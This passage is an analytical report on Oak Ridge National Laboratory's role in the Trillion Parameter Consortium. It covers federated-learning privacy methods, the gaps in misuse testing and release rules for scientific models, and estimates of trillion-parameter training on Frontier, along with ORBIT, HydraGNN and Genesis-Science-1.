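The evidence is weakest for adoption. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL research boosts privacy, security in federated AI* describes two methods from work with Argonne. GDPFed groups participants by how much privacy they need, so that those with looser requirements don't have to add as much noise as the strictest participant. TraMark puts a different hidden watermark in each participant's copy of a model, so that the owner can trace a leak. Kotevska and colleagues include both methods as demonstrations, and the TraMark demonstration uses ten clients and a standard set of small images.

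The large deployments in the same paper used software developed outside Oak Ridge. Three nuclear weapons laboratories compared frameworks from Nvidia, Flower Labs and Argonne. A separate project used Argonne's framework to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model across four supercomputers, including Frontier. Oak Ridge has its own framework, OmniFed, but it came out only in 2025, perhaps too late for either project.

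There is no known case of a TPC member using Oak Ridge's methods because of the consortium. This could be because a voluntary body works by example and good methods take years to spread. The Baltimore session gives that explanation some support, since groups that had met the same problems separately later wrote up their lessons together. If the explanation is right, other laboratories should eventually use the methods. Oak Ridge's claim is plausible for privacy and uncertainty, but the laboratory has brought no known work to TPC that could support it for safety in the sense of preventing misuse.

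### An accurate model that could help make a pathogen

Suppose a TPC member trains a biology model that predicts very accurately how genetic changes affect a virus, with well-calibrated uncertainty. The model would also be useful to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen.

The model is excellent by the standard of scientific reliability. It also does well under Oak Ridge's "assured" heading, which makes it more dangerous, because a malicious user could use good uncertainty estimates to decide which predictions to rely on. Cybersecurity could prevent theft of the model, but it would not help if the developers published it. Tests for bias would not detect the problem.

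A privacy review could miss it too. *From Pilots to Production* recommends a "release-risk check" before a federation shares a model or its outputs. The check is meant to stop confidential data from leaking, so a model trained entirely on public data could pass easily and still be dangerous.

Tests for misuse could catch the problem. CHEMRISK rightly measures dangerous ability directly, but it covers only chemistry. The life-sciences track that Heidi Hanson helped to organise had safety on its agenda, but none of its talk titles were about misuse. Oak Ridge is aware of the general danger, and its article on trust warns that the technology behind "miracle drugs" can also produce "terrible poisons".

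TPC has no known release rule or safety threshold, so even a good test would not determine what happens to a model that fails it. The member that built the model would decide, under its own policies and national law. This gap would matter most for the large open model that TPC's leaders proposed in 2025, because developers cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

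## Models trained on Frontier and their link to the consortium

In December 2023, a month after TPC's launch, Oak Ridge researchers published *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to train a language model with a trillion parameters, the size in TPC's name. They worked out how to spread such a model over many of Frontier's processors and measured how fast the training ran. They stopped training the trillion-parameter model after ten steps because they were interested in speed and had no plans to complete it.

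### Splitting a model across processors

Each of Frontier's nodes is a computer with eight graphics processors (GPUs), each with 64 gigabytes of memory. Training a model takes far more memory than its parameters alone. Dash and colleagues count 14 bytes per parameter: six for the parameter itself, which the software stores at two levels of precision, four for the gradient (how the parameter should change), and four for a running record of earlier gradients. A trillion parameters therefore need 14 terabytes.

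Elsewhere in the study they give the requirement as 24 terabytes. They don't explain the difference, but the lower figure leaves out the intermediate results of the calculation and the overhead of the software. The higher figure would fill at least 375 GPUs:

24,000 gigabytes ÷ 64 gigabytes = 375

Even 14 terabytes would need 219. The team therefore had to divide the model, and it combined several ways of doing so.

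Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the network across several GPUs. A layer consists mostly of large tables of numbers, so each GPU can hold a slice of every table, do its share of the multiplication and combine its result with those of the other GPUs. The GPUs have to combine results for every layer, which requires very fast connections. The links between Frontier's nodes are slower than those inside a node, so the team kept each tensor-parallel group within one node's eight GPUs.

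Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, which work in sequence as on an assembly line. The team divided the trillion-parameter model's 128 layers into 64 stages of two layers each. Later stages are idle until the first pieces of data reach them, and early stages are idle at the end, after they have processed their last piece. The idle time is roughly the number of stages divided by the number of pieces in a batch, or about 4% with 64 stages and 1,600 pieces.

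One copy of the model occupied 8 × 64 = 512 GPUs. Data parallelism adds more copies, each trained on different text, and the software averages their adjustments after every batch. In the largest test, six copies ran on 3,072 GPUs.

### How fast the training ran

The standard training software was written for Nvidia's GPUs, and Frontier's come from AMD. Dash and colleagues first had to convert the code, and then ran an automated search for good settings on a model with 175 billion parameters. Many of the trial runs failed, mostly because they ran out of memory. The final recipes gave these results:

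| Parameters | Operations per second on each GPU | Share of the GPU's theoretical peak | Strong scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 73.5 trillion | 38% | none given |
| 175 billion | 69.2 trillion | 36% | 90% on 1,024 GPUs |
| 1 trillion | 61.2 trillion | 32% | 87% on 3,072 GPUs |

Scaling efficiency is the share of the ideal speed-up that a team achieves by adding processors. In a strong scaling test, the total work stays the same, so adding GPUs leaves each one with less to do, and communication takes up more of the time. In a weak scaling test, which is easier, the work grows with the number of GPUs. Training for both larger models reached 100% efficiency in the weak scaling test.

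These are good results, but 3,072 GPUs are only about 4% of Frontier. Using the rest would take more than adding copies of the model, because each copy adds 1,600 text samples to the batch, and Dash and colleagues warn that very large batches can make training go wrong. The largest batch they knew of for training an open language model was about 8,000 samples, and six copies need 9,600.

### How long a full run would take

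At about six operations per parameter per token, training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations. If Frontier could sustain 1.6 exaflops per second (1.6 × 10^18 operations), the run would last about 43 days:

6 × 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^18) ≈ 3.75 × 10^6 seconds

For 20 trillion tokens, the amount that Dash and colleagues use as an example, it would last about 2.4 years.

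The rate of 1.6 exaflops is borrowed from a different kind of model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ORBIT*, measured it on 49,152 GPUs with a climate model of 10 billion parameters. Their version with 113 billion parameters, which is closer in size to a trillion, ran at less than half that speed. The estimate depends heavily on which measurement one uses:

| Measured rate | Exaflops per second | 1 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens |
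|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT, 10 billion parameters, 49,152 GPUs | 1.6 | 43 days | 2.4 years |
| ORBIT, 113 billion parameters, 49,152 GPUs | 0.68 | 102 days | 5.6 years |
| Trillion-parameter language model, 3,072 GPUs | 0.19 | 1 year | 20 years |

These figures leave out time lost to crashes and time used by other scientists. They also make TPC's early estimate of 23 days on Aurora look optimistic. At 1.6 exaflops, the same job would take more than nine months, about twelve times as long. Aurora is a different machine, but a gap that large suggests that the planners assumed a speed close to the theoretical peak.

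All of this applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model would need far less computation but would still need enough memory to hold all its parameters.

### The Earth-system models

Oak Ridge has trained several foundation models for science, all of them much smaller than a trillion parameters. The largest is ORBIT (Oak Ridge Base Foundation Model for Earth System Predictability). It uses a type of network designed for images and treats each climate variable, such as humidity or wind speed, as a picture of the globe. Wang and colleagues pretrained it on 1.2 million snapshots from ten sets of climate simulations, then fine-tuned it on a reconstruction of real weather since 1979.

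ORBIT had 113 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest earlier foundation model for climate. Its strong scaling efficiency on 49,152 GPUs ranged from 41% to 85%, depending on model size and the number of climate variables.

The published forecasts, however, came from a version with only 115 million parameters, so they don't show how well the 113-billion-parameter version forecasts. The 115-million version was about level with its rivals at one day. At 14 days, it scored up to 52% better than the European weather centre's physics-based model, and at 30 days, up to 9% better than ClimaX, an AI model of the same size. The 10-billion version needed 57% fewer fine-tuning examples than the smallest one to reach a similar score, which is some evidence that size helps.

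ORBIT-2 does a different job, called downscaling, which means turning coarse climate data into detailed maps. Networks of this type compare every patch of a map with every other patch, so doubling the number of patches quadruples the work. Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORBIT-2*, avoided this by cutting the map into tiles and comparing patches only within a tile. For N patches and T tiles, the work is proportional to:

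N² ÷ T

If the tiles stay the same size, T grows with N, so the work grows only in proportion to N. The method works because fine detail in one place depends mainly on conditions nearby. A slight overlap between tiles prevents visible seams.

The largest ORBIT-2 model has 10 billion parameters, compared with ORBIT's 113 billion. This ORBIT-2 model ran at 1.8 exaflops on 32,768 GPUs, and strong scaling efficiency was 92% to 98% across model sizes. That range is much better than ORBIT's, partly because GPUs working on separate tiles rarely need to communicate, though ORBIT's test also used more GPUs and a far larger model.

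The accuracy figures for ORBIT-2 also come from small versions. One with 126 million parameters matched observed temperatures across the United States almost perfectly at a resolution of 7 kilometres (R² of 0.999) and did nearly as well on rainfall (0.979). ORBIT-2 scored 0.90 against satellite measurements of rainfall worldwide, without further training.

### Models of materials and other physical systems

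HydraGNN predicts the energy of a material and the forces on its atoms, which chemists otherwise have to calculate with slow quantum-mechanical methods. It represents a material as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. *Scalable Training of Trustworthy and Energy-Efficient Predictive Graph Foundation Models* (Lupo Pasini, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team trained it on 154 million atomic structures. To find the best design, they tested different networks on up to 8,560 of Frontier's 9,408 nodes at once.

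They define "trustworthy" as "simultaneously accurate and highly confident", which fits the "assured" heading of Oak Ridge's AI Initiative. To find out how confident the model should be, they trained an ensemble of fifteen versions. The average of the fifteen answers is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty:

σ = √[(1/15) × Σ (answer of version i − average)²]

The spread was large for a group of structures whose forces the ensemble predicted badly, so a user would have had a warning. But all fifteen versions used the same type of network and were trained on the same data, so they could all make the same error with little spread.

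The largest HydraGNN model in the Frontier scaling tests had 163 million parameters. The often-quoted figure of two billion comes from a separate study, *Scaling Laws of Graph Neural Networks for Atomistic Materials Modeling* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), in which a team from Georgia Tech and Oak Ridge used Perlmutter, a supercomputer in Berkeley. The team found that enlarging the network brought diminishing returns and that adding data helped more. They suspect that the design of such networks may become the bottleneck beyond two billion parameters. A trillion parameters would therefore probably be the wrong target for this branch of science.

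Oak Ridge's later work has concentrated on data. In *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data*, Lupo Pasini, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 467 million distinct structures from 16 datasets. These datasets rely on different approximations, so their energies are not directly comparable. HydraGNN therefore shares most of its network across all the data but has a separate output section for each dataset. A small additional network blends the 16 predictions according to the material's chemical composition. The team used 2,048 Frontier nodes for the main training, and the finished system could screen 1.1 billion structures in about 50 seconds.

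*MATEY* (2024) presents a foundation model for physical systems, such as fluids and plasmas, in which processes happen at several scales at once. The model was pretrained on standard simulation problems. On two unfamiliar problems, one involving colliding currents of warm fluid and the other magnetised fluids, it did better than a version of the same network that had not been pretrained.

### Whether these are consortium models

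Oak Ridge, a TPC member, trained these models. Whether they are TPC models is better judged by who wrote the papers, who paid for the work and who supplied the computing time than by Oak Ridge's membership. If membership were enough, everything any member builds would belong to the consortium, including the commercial products of member companies.

| Work | Co-authors from outside Oak Ridge | Support acknowledged |
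|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter study | Université Paris-Saclay | Oak Ridge's computing facility |
| ORBIT | AMD | AI Initiative, Department of Energy research grants, Oak Ridge's computing facility |
| ORBIT-2 | AMD, RIKEN | AI Initiative, a Department of Energy grant, computing time from INCITE |
| HydraGNN (2024) | AMD, Berkeley Lab | AI Initiative, computing time from INCITE and Berkeley's computing centre |

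INCITE is a Department of Energy programme through which researchers compete for time on its largest machines. None of the four papers acknowledges TPC.

The lack of any credit to TPC in the papers is strong evidence that it supplied no money or computing time, because researchers normally have to acknowledge the source of both, and TPC has neither to give. It is weaker evidence that TPC contributed no ideas, since few scientists acknowledge a useful conversation at a workshop. Balaprakash, who represented Oak Ridge at the launch, co-wrote all four papers, so ideas could easily have passed between the consortium and these projects in both directions.

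ORBIT-2 is the best candidate for a consortium model, because one of its 16 authors, Mohamed Wahib, works at RIKEN, which helps lead TPC. But Wahib and several of the same Oak Ridge researchers had already written a paper on training with very long sequences in 2023. TPC launched that November, so they almost certainly started working together without its help.

The trillion-parameter study also grew out of earlier work. It came out only a month after the consortium's launch, and three of its authors had already published a paper that year on pretraining open language models for science. By contrast, when Oak Ridge staff and others wrote about federated learning after the Baltimore conference, they drew openly on talks from a TPC session.

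The models are best described as Oak Ridge's own, built with a few partners and federal money. Balaprakash brought some of this work to TPC's attention in a conference talk in San Jose, but that didn't make the models TPC's.

### Who is building a trillion-parameter model for science

The open scientific model that TPC's founders wanted may now come from the US government and a private company. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025, as an effort led by the Department of Energy to double scientific productivity within a decade by using AI. It connects the department's 17 national laboratories, including Oak Ridge, with universities and companies. The first year's portfolio came to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards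 to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.)

One component of the Genesis mission has a name easily confused with TPC's. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* announces funding for a "Transformational AI Model Consortium", which is meant to help provide the mission's technology and data. This consortium appears to be separate from TPC, since TPC was still holding conferences under its own name in June 2026.

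On 22 July 2026, the department and Arcee AI, an American developer of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, announced Genesis-Science-1. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class" language model and software that lets it work through long scientific tasks. The model should be able to repair code, recover when a simulation fails and record how it reached a result, while people keep control of safety, publication and the use of computing time.

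Arcee is responsible for the training and has secured the computing power, but doesn't name the machines. The department's scientists choose the problems, provide data and check the results. Arcee's previous large model was a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters. If Genesis-Science-1 has the same design, it will take far less computation to train than the dense models in the estimates above.

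Arcee promised to release the model by the end of 2026, with a technical report and public demonstrations. By early December there was no sign of a release. Arcee also has competition within the Genesis Mission. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, another American company, will supply open-weight models to the national laboratories.

Neither Arcee nor the Department of Energy mentions TPC in announcing the model. The closest institutional link is Argonne, which helps to lead TPC and also hosts the website where outsiders can offer data, tests and expertise. On that site, the department lists five stages of review for contributions, from scientific fit to final selection. These stages cover what goes into the model, but the announcements don't mention a safety test that the finished model must pass before release. TPC's own plans for an open model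 have the same gap.

Oak Ridge has much to offer such a project, including large collections of scientific data and years of experience training models on AMD hardware. It could take part without TPC, because the department has invited national laboratories, universities, companies and non-profit organisations to apply directly.
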